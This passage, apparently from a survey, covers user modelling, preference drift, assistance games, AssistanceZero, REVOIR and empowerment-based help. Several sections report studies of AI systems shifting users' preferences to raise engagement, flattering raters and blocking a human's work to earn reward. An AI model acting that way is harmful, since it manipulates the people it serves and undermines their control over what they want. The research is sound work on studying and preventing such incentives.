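Some recommenders make a cruder version of this adjustment. *ClawRec* (Wu, Ou and colleagues, 2026) keeps a user's current tasks separate from their lasting preferences. A task is "active" while recent behavior supports it, "cooling" when that support stops or the task seems nearly finished, and "expired" after that. The system ignores expired tasks unless new evidence revives them. It records a lasting preference only after repeated or explicit evidence, so someone who compares pushchairs for a week shouldn't still see advertisements for them years later.

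In tests on simulated users, 69 percent of ClawRec's 20-item recommendation lists contained something that fitted the user's next step, compared with 61 percent for the best rival. These users moved through a series of distinct life events, which suits a system built around tasks that begin and end.

### Asking the same people five months later

To measure how much people's wants drift, researchers have to ask the same people again. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) did this in *DRACULA* with users of a research agent, a system that answers a question by searching scientific papers and writing a report.

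Over five weeks, 19 computer science researchers chose questions that interested them. For each question, the agent proposed eight actions, such as adding a section on datasets or explaining concepts with analogies. The researchers ticked the actions they wanted, then read the resulting report and judged whether the agent had carried out those actions well. This produced 8,103 choices and 5,230 judgments. The agent was better at carrying out actions than at proposing ones that people wanted.

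Balepur and colleagues then had language models predict the choices. They scored each model by averaging how well it identified the actions people picked and how well it identified those they rejected. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scored 0.50.

| What GPT-5 received | Score |
|---|---|
| The user's own past choices | 0.683 |
| Past choices from all users | 0.614 |
| Five rules inferred from the user's past choices | 0.631 |
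| Five rules written by the user | 0.603 |

Past choices therefore predicted new ones better than stated preferences did. Part of the gap comes from format, since five rules hold much less information than hundreds of choices. But the rules GPT-5 inferred also scored higher than the users' own, and the order was the same with two other models.

A follow-up supported the same conclusion. Eighteen of the researchers wrote ten new questions each, and the system proposed actions using different information about each researcher. The researchers picked 86 percent of the actions that the system based on their past choices and 74 percent of those it based on their stated rules. Actions based on the question alone did nearly as well, at 82 percent.

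People may know what they think of a particular case without being able to state the rule behind their opinion. That could reconcile this finding with the MovieLens results, in which people predicted their own film ratings better than the recommenders did. MovieLens asked its members about a particular film, whereas these researchers had to sum up their wishes in five general rules.

Five months after the first study, 18 of the researchers chose again for four of their old questions. Balepur and colleagues used the new choices to predict the old ones and got a score of 0.672, barely above the 0.664 GPT-5 scored on the same items using each person's earlier history. Scores for individual people ranged from 0.434 to 0.945.

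Some of the changes came from new goals. One person dropped an action because they were now "interested in solutions, not new insights". Another had first wanted a report on detecting falls to open with definitions, to suit the audience they had in mind. The second time, they were reading it for themselves and already knew what a fall was.

It is harder to say how much of the disagreement was drift. People also answer inconsistently when nothing has changed, and the study didn't include a retest after a day or two to measure that inconsistency. Each person answered four questions, so the individual scores are also rough.

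GPT-5 matched the least consistent users' old choices better than the users themselves did. That would be of little use to someone whose aims had changed. A system scored on agreement with old choices gets full credit for reproducing even those the user would no longer make.

Newer data was only slightly more useful than older data within the original five weeks. GPT-5 scored 0.664 with a user's newest 100 choices and 0.661 with the oldest 100. Discarding old data helped Instacart because shopping had changed almost overnight, but here it would mostly have removed useful examples.

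### When the system changes what people want

A recommender can raise engagement by finding items that match the user's preferences or by shifting those preferences toward the items it has. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used a simulation to study the second method in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*.

Carroll and colleagues simulated users who chose items according to their current preferences, but whose preferences gradually moved toward whatever they expected the feed to offer. Users with particular preferences chose more consistently, which made them easier to please. The researchers trained one recommender to maximize engagement at the next step and another to maximize it over the long run. They scored the chosen items by the users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed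 with a random feed. They call the changes that occur with a random feed "natural" shifts.

| Preferences used for scoring | Next-step recommender | Long-run recommender | Long-run recommender with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement by driving users toward one small region of preferences. Its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by what users had wanted at the start. The next-step recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, though less. The version with safeguards gave equal weight to all three scores during training. It got about 30 percent less engagement than the long-run recommender but rated far higher when judged by users' original preferences.

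The safeguards also worked when the researchers trained the recommender on a model learned only from past recommendations and choices, without access to the users' true preferences. A company could therefore try to estimate how a new algorithm would shift users' preferences before releasing it. It would need varied data and, as with any goal inference, an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.

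The simulation shows that the incentive can exist, but not how strong it is on real platforms. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting that rewarded the recommender for changing users. A random feed is also an imperfect substitute for life without a recommender, since it influences people too.

Neither kind of user model, by itself, prevents a system from changing what its users want. A habit predictor's forecasts may improve as users become more predictable. A goal model may correctly infer the new preferences and serve them, without any record that it helped create them. The better it predicts how people's wants respond to what it shows them, the more effectively it can change those wants if its training rewards that.

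Checking a system's inferences against what users later say doesn't establish that the inferences were correct. *Mental AI* (2026) gives the example of a system that infers anxiety from someone's language and adjusts its questions and advice. If the person later reports anxiety, the system may have detected the anxiety, caused it, or taught them to describe their feelings that way.

A fall in engagement is ambiguous too. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which some users notice that their opinions are moving too far from where they began and click less to stop it. A system that took fewer clicks as a sign of new interests would misread these users, because they are trying to keep the opinions they had.

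### Whose wants should count

Even a system that could track every change in a user's wants would have to decide which wants to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. If the assistant obeys, it overrides her earlier request. It might also have talked her out of her worries about health because that was the easiest way to make her truly satisfied.

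To study such cases, they extend the standard mathematical model of decisions so that the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, θ (theta), which the system's actions can change. The same action can then be good under one θ and bad under another.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. Over three steps, his ratings total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 if the system converts him and 0 if it shows him nothing. A system that adds up his ratings as they occur will therefore convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead, although the original Bob never wants to see such content, even if he becomes a believer.

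Using the initial ratings would protect Bob, but it fails in other cases. If he is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one and pull him back if he starts to change his mind. People can also start out wanting a life they will dislike. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but will hate being one. A system that follows his original ambition will make him a poet and keep him at it.

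Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose wants should count, and find a flaw in each.

| What the system tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's wants at each moment | It pays to make their wants easier to satisfy, as with Bob |
| Their wants at the end | Manipulation can pay even in a single step |
| Their wants at the start | The system may lock those wants in, or make Derek miserable |
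| The wants they would have had without the system | It can't help them develop beyond that, and can still push Derek into poetry |
| Their wants at each moment, without altering how those wants develop | Doing nothing is often the only option left |
| Their wants at the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the system can't plan |
| One set of wants chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose it |
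| Every set of wants they could come to have, by never doing worse than inaction for any of them | Doing nothing is again often the only option |

Several of these resemble existing systems. Recommenders trained on long-run engagement mostly serve what users want at each moment. Language models trained on people's ratings of finished answers are closer to serving what users want at the end, so training can reward them for flattering the raters.

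Changing how far ahead a system plans doesn't solve the problem. A short horizon rules out slow manipulation, because the reward comes too late to count. But it favors clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. With a longer horizon, the system can account for that lost trust, but slow manipulation can also become worthwhile.

The mathematics can't show which changes are acceptable, either. The numbers for Bob would also fit a child who hates practicing the piano at first and later loves it, and many people would approve of a parent who insisted on the practice. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story about the same model can make the influence seem welcome. They assume that the system knows exactly how a person's wants respond to its actions, so better inference wouldn't remove the difficulty.

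Later wants may be more trustworthy because people learn from experience and often understand themselves better over time, but earlier wants formed before the system had a chance to shape them. *Moral Change or Noise?*, a 2025 paper on people whose moral choices shift over time, suggests looking at how the change came about. Later choices might reflect a more considered view, or people might have stopped weighing all the information they were given. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) questions whether people have a finished set of wants at any time, because they partly form their preferences while interacting with a system.

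Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage, without a theory of which version's wants count, to help friends whose wants are changing. Designers can be cautious and do only what every version of the person would accept, or they can decide which kinds of influence are legitimate and risk being wrong. Carroll and colleagues also suggest letting people express preferences about how their own wants should change, which their model can't yet represent directly. Alice's first request was partly such a preference, since she foresaw that she would want junk food later and told the assistant in advance what to do about it.

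## Assistance games: helping while unsure of the goal

A system that infers goals usually has to help before it is certain of them. It can act on its best guess, ask the user, or wait for more evidence. An assistance game models these choices as a single planning problem in which the human and the system share a reward function that only the human knows at the start.

### The rules of the game

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) studies a version in which someone clicks through folders to reach the one where they want to save a file. The assistant sees every click but not the destination, and it can offer shortcuts. The game consists of a set of situations, one set of actions for the person and another for the assistant, a rule for how actions change the situation, and a set of possible goals with a starting probability for each. The assistant's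 actions usually include doing nothing. The person can follow any policy, even a suboptimal one.

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues (2016) write the shared reward at each step as

R(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ)

Here *s* is the situation, *a*ᴴ the human's action and *a*ᴿ the assistant's. The parameter θ now stands for the goal, which only the human sees. The human is also a player and can take into account that the assistant is learning. Because both players receive the same reward, the human benefits from teaching and the assistant from learning, so a designer doesn't have to program either aim.

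In an assistance game, the assistant's reward depends on what the person wants, not on whether they approve of the help. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that this removes an incentive to deceive users, which training on people's ratings can create.

### Planning with a hidden goal

If the designers already have a model of the human's policy, which gives the probability of each human action for each situation and goal, the assistant faces a planning problem with only one player, in which everything is visible except the goal. This is a *partially observable Markov decision process*. Fern and colleagues describe it as a collection of identical worlds, one for each goal. The assistant can't see which world it is in. If it knew, it could plan in the ordinary way.

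Each human action is evidence about the goal, and the assistant uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about that goal. Its plan must specify an action for every belief it might come to hold. An action that makes no direct progress on the task can still be the best choice if it improves the assistant's belief, because every later action benefits from a better understanding of the goal.

Finding the best plan can be extremely hard. Fern and colleagues proved that it is *PSPACE-complete* even when every action has a predictable effect. This puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. But their proof relies on an unusual case in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

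They also studied an easier version, in which the person does well alone, accepts useful help and loses nothing from useless help. Here, the assistant can simply help with the action it considers most likely. Suppose there are 16 equally likely folders, and the person always takes the same route to each. Whenever the assistant guesses wrong, the person's actual action had a probability of at most one half, so the true folder's probability at least doubles. It can double only four times between 1/16 and 1, so the assistant makes at most four wrong guesses, however long the route is.

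Fern and colleagues tested similar assistants in two simple games with human players and in a folder navigator. The assistants substantially reduced people's effort in all three. In other settings, though, bad help can do harm, so the assistant has to consider whether to help at all.

### Act, ask or wait

Suppose the smart pantry's owner asks it to get snacks for the weekend. The pantry assigns a probability of 0.7 to the owner having guests and needing a large order, and 0.3 to the owner being alone and needing a small one. The right order is worth 10 units to the owner and the wrong one −5. The effort of answering a question subtracts 1 unit.

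If the pantry places the large order now, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5. If it asks first and gets a truthful answer, it will place the right order, for a value of 10 − 1 = 9 after subtracting the penalty for asking. Before that penalty, the answer raises the expected value by 10 − 5.5 = 4.5. This is its *value of information*, and the pantry should ask whenever the penalty is below 4.5. If the owner's answers were wrong one time in ten, asking would have an expected value of 7.5, still more than ordering now.

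If the probability of guests is *p*, ordering at once is worth 15*p* − 5. This exceeds 9 when *p* is above about 0.93, so the pantry should then order without asking the owner.

Other changes can also make asking a poor choice:

- If the owner can fix a wrong order for 2 units of effort, acting now is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4.
- If the owner's calendar will show by tomorrow whether guests are coming, and a day's delay costs half a unit, waiting is worth 9.5.
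- If the question is whether the guests will arrive on Friday or Saturday, and the order would be the same, the answer is worth nothing, however uncertain the pantry was about it.

An assistant can also choose an action that keeps several goals within reach. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) compared two methods in a puzzle with doors, keys and gems. One minimized the expected cost across all possible goals, weighted by their estimated probabilities, which kept both likely goals reachable. The other picked one goal at random according to those probabilities and pursued it, which could put the alternative out of reach. However, in a puzzle where the system inferred the goal inaccurately, the expected-cost method failed, while the random one sometimes helped.

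When talking is impractical, a robot can act so that the person's next action helps reveal their goal. For example, recipes for pancakes and muffins both start with mixing batter, so a robot that helped to finish the batter would soon see whether the person reached for a pan or a muffin tin. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues used a planner that balances learning the person's goal against progress on the task. In a cooking task with up to 30 meals, it identified the goal earlier and more accurately than the methods they compared it with. A planner designed only to gather information took many wrong actions. The method needs a list of the possible meals and assumes that the person doesn't change their mind partway through.

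### Ten to the power of 400 houses

Most research on assistance games used about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger game in a version of Minecraft, a block-building video game. A human player builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten types of block including air, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Placing or breaking a block gives both players +1 if it brings the structure closer to the blueprint and −1 if it moves the structure further away.

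Some kinds of help require little knowledge of the goal. Almost every house needs a foundation, for example, so the assistant can dig one once the human has marked the outline. Adding decorations requires much more specific knowledge of what the human wants.

Standard reinforcement learning failed at this task. Early in training, most blocks that the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own correct blocks helped slightly. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that with this reward the setup is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

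The researchers' own algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. This search requires predicting what follows from each move and evaluating the result. In the building game, the result of a move depends on what the human does next, and its value depends on the hidden blueprint.

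AssistanceZero therefore trains one part of its network to predict the probability of each type of block at each location in the finished house, and another to predict the probability of each possible next action by the human. Its search uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions before the assistant acts. AssistanceZero learns to predict the goal separately, whereas standard reinforcement learning had to learn both the goal and how to act on it from the same noisy reward.

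In a first test with a simulated human, the AssistanceZero assistant reduced the human's building actions from 200 to 158 and built about 27 percent of the house. The best assistant trained with standard reinforcement learning built about 7 percent. AssistanceZero did just as well with search turned off after training, so its advantage didn't come from extra computation during the game.

### Simulating the builder

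Training took far more games than people could have played, so the assistant practiced with simulated humans. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half done alone and half with an experienced player helping, and compared several ways of imitating these people.

| Builder | Error in predicting people's actions | House finished after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
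| People | – | 42% | 80% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 17% | 41% |
| Reward maximizer | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Clone combined with planning | 1.98 | 44% | 75% |

The error is the average of −log π(*a* | *s*) over the actions of people building alone, which behavioral cloning minimizes, so lower is better. The clone predicted single actions best but built at less than half the speed of people, apparently because its small errors compounded. The reward maximizer had the blueprint and worked toward it efficiently, so it built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. Another reward maximizer, trained to approximate a Boltzmann model, predicted even worse, with an error of 12.23.

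The combined model searches for actions that help build the house but favors those to which the clone assigns a high probability. It predicted people's actions almost as well as the clone did and built at about the same speed as people. When paired with other simulated humans, assistants trained with combined models also generally performed best.

AssistanceZero's goal inference therefore depends partly on habit prediction. To infer which house a person wants, the assistant has to know how people build with a particular house in mind, and the recordings were a better guide to this than assuming near-optimal behavior. As with GRAIL, though, the recordings were labeled with the goal, in this case the blueprint.

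### Simulated and real builders

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. The first, which resembles code completion, learned from 10,000 simulated building sessions with the blueprint removed and acted only when it was confident about what the human would do next. They trained the first further on the recordings of the experienced helper to make the second. They tested all three assistants with the combined model simulating the human.

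| Assistant | Human's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict the builder | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to imitate the helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

About 90 percent of the house was built in every case, and slightly more with AssistanceZero. The test favored AssistanceZero because it had trained with the same simulated human.

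Human participants also found AssistanceZero more helpful than the helper-imitating assistant. After a practice build, each participant built the same house four more times, in random order: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. On a five-point scale, their average helpfulness ratings were 1.7 for the imitating assistant, 3.1 for AssistanceZero and 4.0 for the expert. AssistanceZero also significantly reduced the number of blocks they had to place or break compared with building alone. Participants were impressed by how it handled corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

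The person's predicted next action isn't necessarily a good one for the assistant, which may be more useful building the roof while the person works on a wall. But the experiment is a weak test of imitation, because only nine of the recorded sessions included a helper to imitate. The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings to make the best use of those nine, but an imitator trained on thousands of such sessions might do much better.

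The study also didn't compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained on human feedback, the usual method for chatbots. More than half of an assistant's actions in the game are typically movements, and a rater would find it hard to judge whether stepping left was more helpful than moving up. The study therefore shows that assistance games can work with an enormous number of goals, but not that they beat the best alternative. Helping in the game is also easier than helping with most work, because every block is either right or wrong and the blueprint never changes.

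### When a language model should ask

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in assistance games, with messages as the actions and a hidden description of the user's task as the goal. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same framework without any training. Its method, REVOIR, compares acting with asking on each of its turns in a conversation, as in the pantry example.

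REVOIR first has a language model propose several things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. These weighted guesses serve as the assistant's belief about what the user wants. The model then proposes questions, and REVOIR simulates how a user with each intention would answer and estimates how good the assistant's next action would be after each answer. It subtracts a penalty for the user's effort in reading the question and writing the answer, and asks only if the result is better than acting at once. If users can correct the assistant, the value of acting also includes what the assistant would learn from a correction.

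Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated household tasks, such as making an omelet for a user with a hidden preference for non-dairy milk. When its prompt included other users' preferences as examples, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the user's preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. An assistant that always asked scored about six points lower than REVOIR, so asking more questions didn't guarantee better help. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about half the preferences.

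REVOIR was also tested on ambiguous factual questions. A version that chose questions by how much they would reduce uncertainty, without considering whether the answer would improve the response, was nearly as accurate but asked more questions. Letting users correct wrong answers reduced the total number of questions and corrections for REVOIR but increased it for every other method in that comparison. Similarly, in the pantry example, ordering at once was the better choice when mistakes were easy to correct.

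Giving a language model more time to reason didn't have this effect. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, and its answers didn't consistently improve. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that such models use the extra reasoning to polish an answer instead of considering whether they understood the question.

REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only when combined with another. The users in these experiments were all language models. Real users may ignore a question, misread it or answer a different one, and the value the assistant assigns to their time may be wrong.

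### Treating an action as a message

People who know an assistant is watching may choose actions partly to show what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a robot that doesn't account for this can't be steered.

A person and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks, and two blocks are already stacked. The low shape needs two more blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth. The person wants the low shape, but the robot initially assigns it a probability of only 0.2.

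Suppose the person places a block at the side. A robot that assumes people simply carry out the task expects this move every time from someone who wants the low shape, and half the time from someone who wants the tall one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the low shape rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. The robot still assigns the tall shape a higher probability, so it places the last block on top, completing that shape. If the person had started on top instead, the robot would have added the side block and completed the tall shape too, so the person can't get the low shape with either first move.

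This happens whenever the low shape's starting probability is below one third. Assuming the person is more rational doesn't help, because even a perfectly rational person who wants the tall shape has no reason to prefer one order over the other. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an "inference ceiling".

*Pragmatic inference* removes this ambiguity by treating an action as something the person may have chosen in order to be understood. Someone who wanted the tall shape could have made that clear by placing the block on top. Placing it at the side therefore indicates the low shape, and the robot can become certain of this as long as it initially gave the low shape a probability above zero. Signaling this way adds no work for the person, since both shapes need a block at the side.

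Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy in games where every goal has its own signal and signaling never lowers the reward. Many tasks don't meet those conditions, and the proof also assumes that the person is almost perfectly rational. The incentive to signal can also be tiny. Someone who wants the tall shape will get it in either order unless the robot makes a mistake, and a clear signal only makes a mistake less likely. If each correct block is worth 1 point, signaling gains that person 0.44 points when the robot's β is 1, but only about 0.07 when β is 5.

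A pragmatic robot, which expects people to signal their goal, can do worse than a literal one if they don't. Suppose that 80 percent of people want the tall shape, and half of those start at the side without thinking about the robot. The pragmatic robot will complete the wrong shape for that half, so it will be right for 60 percent of people overall. The literal robot always completes the tall shape and is right for 80 percent. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that in any game with a shared reward, a literal robot paired with a human who teaches performs better than a pragmatic robot paired with a human who doesn't.

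Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, which gives them more control over the outcome even if the robot's model of them is wrong. In the example, anyone who learns the convention can get either shape from the pragmatic robot, but nobody can get the low shape from the literal one. This is a good argument for robots that the same person uses every day, but the literal reading may be safer for a machine that people use once. The researchers worked through the block example mathematically but didn't test it with people.

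### People without a single reward function

An assistance game assumes that the person has a reward function for the assistant to discover. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that this assumption is a judgment about values, presented as a modeling choice. The paper draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A reward function has to rank every pair of outcomes, so it can't fully represent someone who has no ranking for some pairs. This objection goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which assumes that people have a reward function.

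The pantry's owner might want to be a generous host and also to keep junk food out of the house, with no set way to trade one off against the other. An assistant could keep the two aims separate and discard only orders that are worse for both than some other order. But it still has to place one of the remaining orders. Spizzirri points out that it must then weight the aims, choose arbitrarily, or ask the owner every time, which doesn't scale.

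The objection is weaker for limited tasks. A Minecraft player with a blueprint has something close to a single reward function, and Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for tools with a narrow job and outside supervision. It is also practical for such tools to ask about the occasional hard case. The objection is much stronger against an assistant that makes many consequential decisions on its own, where a wrong weighting could go unnoticed for a long time.

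Spizzirri's main concern is specifications that stop changing. The 2016 assistance game has this weakness because θ is fixed, even though the assistant's belief about it can change. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which the human may have a different preference in each round. The assistant sees only the human's action and, afterward, how good the result was.

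They give the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee for this game. Over many rounds, the two players' average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The guarantee requires that the assistant's behavior doesn't influence the human's later preferences, so it wouldn't cover a recommender that changes its users' tastes. It also assumes that a single number measures how good each round was.

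### Helping without a goal

An assistant could avoid inferring people's goals by making it easier for them to reach whatever goal they have. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) measure how well an assistant does this by the person's *empowerment*, roughly the logarithm of the number of different future situations the person can bring about. For example, a robot raises someone's empowerment by opening a door to a new room, but not by opening a door that is too small for them or a second door to the same room.

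Du and colleagues compared the empowerment method with goal inference in a grid where an assistant could move heavy blocks surrounding a simulated person. When the assistant considered two possible goals, including the true one, goal inference succeeded in all 100 trials, and the person took 2.6 steps on average. Its success rate fell to 55 percent when the true goal was missing from the set, and to 50 percent when every square was a possible goal. The empowerment method always succeeded, but the person took 4.8 steps on average.

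Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the square that the person wanted to reach. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so both stayed stuck. An assistant that increased the person's empowerment would have moved the block away. Du and colleagues suggest that an assistant infer the goal when it can and increase the person's empowerment when it can't.

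They also had 20 people play a spacecraft-landing game with a copilot that couldn't see the landing site. People landed successfully 17 percent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 percent with one that also received a reward for keeping the craft easy to control. When that extra reward was too large, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing, because a hovering craft can still go almost anywhere.

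Computing empowerment is hard in complex environments. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues (2024) estimate it with neural networks, counting only the effects of actions the person tends to take. In one kitchen of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, their assistant scored 91 points, compared with 39 for one that inferred a reward function and 69 for one that acted at random. Its lead was smaller in two other kitchens. These tests used a behavioral clone in place of a human player.

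Myers and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, greater empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum for the average reward people can expect. One condition is that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all situations, so the guarantee depends on an assumption about goals even though the assistant doesn't infer them.

People often give up options to get what they want. Myers and colleagues mention a family that has fewer choices of vacation after having a child. The pantry's owner bought small bags of Doritos to have fewer options in the evening, and an assistant that kept every size in stock would undo that.

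Giving the user more options can also leave someone else with fewer. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports that an assistant maximizing a user's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 106 of 110 grid layouts. Giving equal weight to both people's empowerment increased the bystander's in about half of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to writing code, using a method that depends on prediction. The assistant should write the next stretch of code when it is easy to predict, because the programmer has little to decide, and stop when several continuations are plausible, so that the programmer can choose. To train the assistant, the researchers took programs that people had written and had a language model estimate how likely each successive piece of text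 was. The assistant learned to continue only while the combined probability stayed above a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the assistant would write three pieces and stop, because the combined probability is 0.68 after three and 0.21 after four.

In a study with 18 programmers, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 percent of the time. The assistant made 38 percent fewer suggestions than the alternative, and people accepted them 31 percent more often and later deleted less of the accepted code. It never represents the program's purpose. It uses habit prediction to decide when to leave the choice to the programmer, which avoids many wrong guesses about the goal. But this doesn't protect against common mistakes, which can be as predictable as correct code.

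## How to test whether a system has inferred a goal

Ellis and colleagues described their coding assistant in enough detail for readers to tell whether it infers a goal. Companies seldom explain their products that fully, and even the engineers who train a large neural network can't easily tell from its parameters whether it represents goals, so they have to test the network.

Researchers usually test a user model by its accuracy on *held-out* actions, which they record along with the training data but don't use for training. These actions normally come from the same people in the same circumstances, where habits and goals lead to much the same behavior. On ordinary mornings, the clone of the walker even made better predictions than the goal model, although nothing in the clone represents the café. Testing both models on more ordinary mornings would only confirm the clone's lead.

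*Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. A correct answer doesn't show that a model reasoned about anyone's mind if it could have answered without doing so. Even when a question calls for such reasoning, the model may have used a statistical shortcut instead.

### Three changes that separate habits from goals

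A better test changes something that matters to the goal while leaving the habit's usual cues in place. Outcome devaluation experiments do this with rats. With a user model, researchers can make the outcome worthless to the user, block the usual way of reaching it, or change what the user knows, and then check whether the model's prediction changes to fit the goal.

The table gives the probability that the walker turns toward the café in each case, assuming they would go to the library if the café were shut.

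| Morning | Clone | Goal model | Goal model that tracks what the walker knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Café shut, and the walker knows | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Street closed past the turn, and the walker knows | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Street closed past the turn, but the walker hasn't heard | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Only the last row separates the two goal models.

If a system's forecast doesn't change, it may have learned only a habit. But it may also have received no information about the closure, which testers can check, or it may have correctly forecast that the walker will turn anyway. The cinema regulars kept eating popcorn when it was stale, so a system that expected them to stop would have been wrong. Testers should therefore examine how the system would help as well as what it forecasts. A system with a good model of the regulars could expect them to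 finish a box of stale popcorn and still advise them not to buy it.

A forecast that does change is also ambiguous, because unfamiliar input can disrupt any model. Testers can check for this by making an irrelevant change, such as repainting the café, which should leave the forecast the same. A system trained on many people's logs may also have learned the habits of others whose café shut. Testers can make this explanation less likely by combining changes in ways the training data probably doesn't contain.

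Even a system that passes all three tests may have inferred the wrong goal, because a test can only rule out goals that would have led to different behavior in that test. Suppose the system has inferred that the walker wants coffee, but the walker goes to the café to see a friend who works there. The system's forecasts would be right in every row of the table but wrong on the friend's day off.

### How people explain each other's routines

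People attribute both habits and plans to each other. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) showed 264 people a map on which someone took the shortest route home from work, either twice or eight times. A new shortcut then opened. Among participants who had seen the old route twice, 94 percent predicted that the person would take the shortcut, compared with 86 percent of those who had seen it eight times. The researchers then told everyone that the person had kept to the old route, and asked why. Participants mentioned habit or routine in 43 percent of explanations after two trips and 57 percent after eight.

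The participants probably expected too much planning. Gershman and colleagues cite a study of virtual mazes in which, after nine repetitions, most people overlooked half of the shortcuts that later became available. When the question mentioned habits, participants thought a commuter was more likely to miss the shortcut the longer they had used the old route. Otherwise, the number of days made no significant difference.

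Habits mattered much more in a story about a door. A man starting a new job learns that his office door will jam if he turns the knob counterclockwise. Participants predicted what he would do on a scale from 0 (definitely counterclockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). Their average was 83 if his doorknobs at home turned clockwise, but 41 if they turned counterclockwise, so they then leaned toward expecting him to jam the door. When others read that he had jammed it and trapped a coworker inside, 32 of 41 attributed this to habit and only one thought he had meant to do it. In a further experiment where his doorknobs at home turned counterclockwise, the average prediction was 33 if he acted at once and 64 if he hesitated first.

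A user model that reasoned like the participants would represent both habits and goals, and would give habits more weight when the user is in a hurry. But human judgment is an imperfect standard for testing such a model, because a system that agreed with the participants about the shortcut would share their tendency to expect too much planning.

### Checking a system's answers against each other

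Researchers can also ask a system what someone wants and check whether its answer is consistent with its predictions of what that person will do. Inverse planning uses the same model to infer goals and predict actions, so the two should agree.

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, ran this check on GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. In their stories, a man stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The man likes at least one of the fruits, and his beliefs about what each container holds may be wrong. The researchers gave the model all 243 combinations and recorded the probability it assigned to each container.

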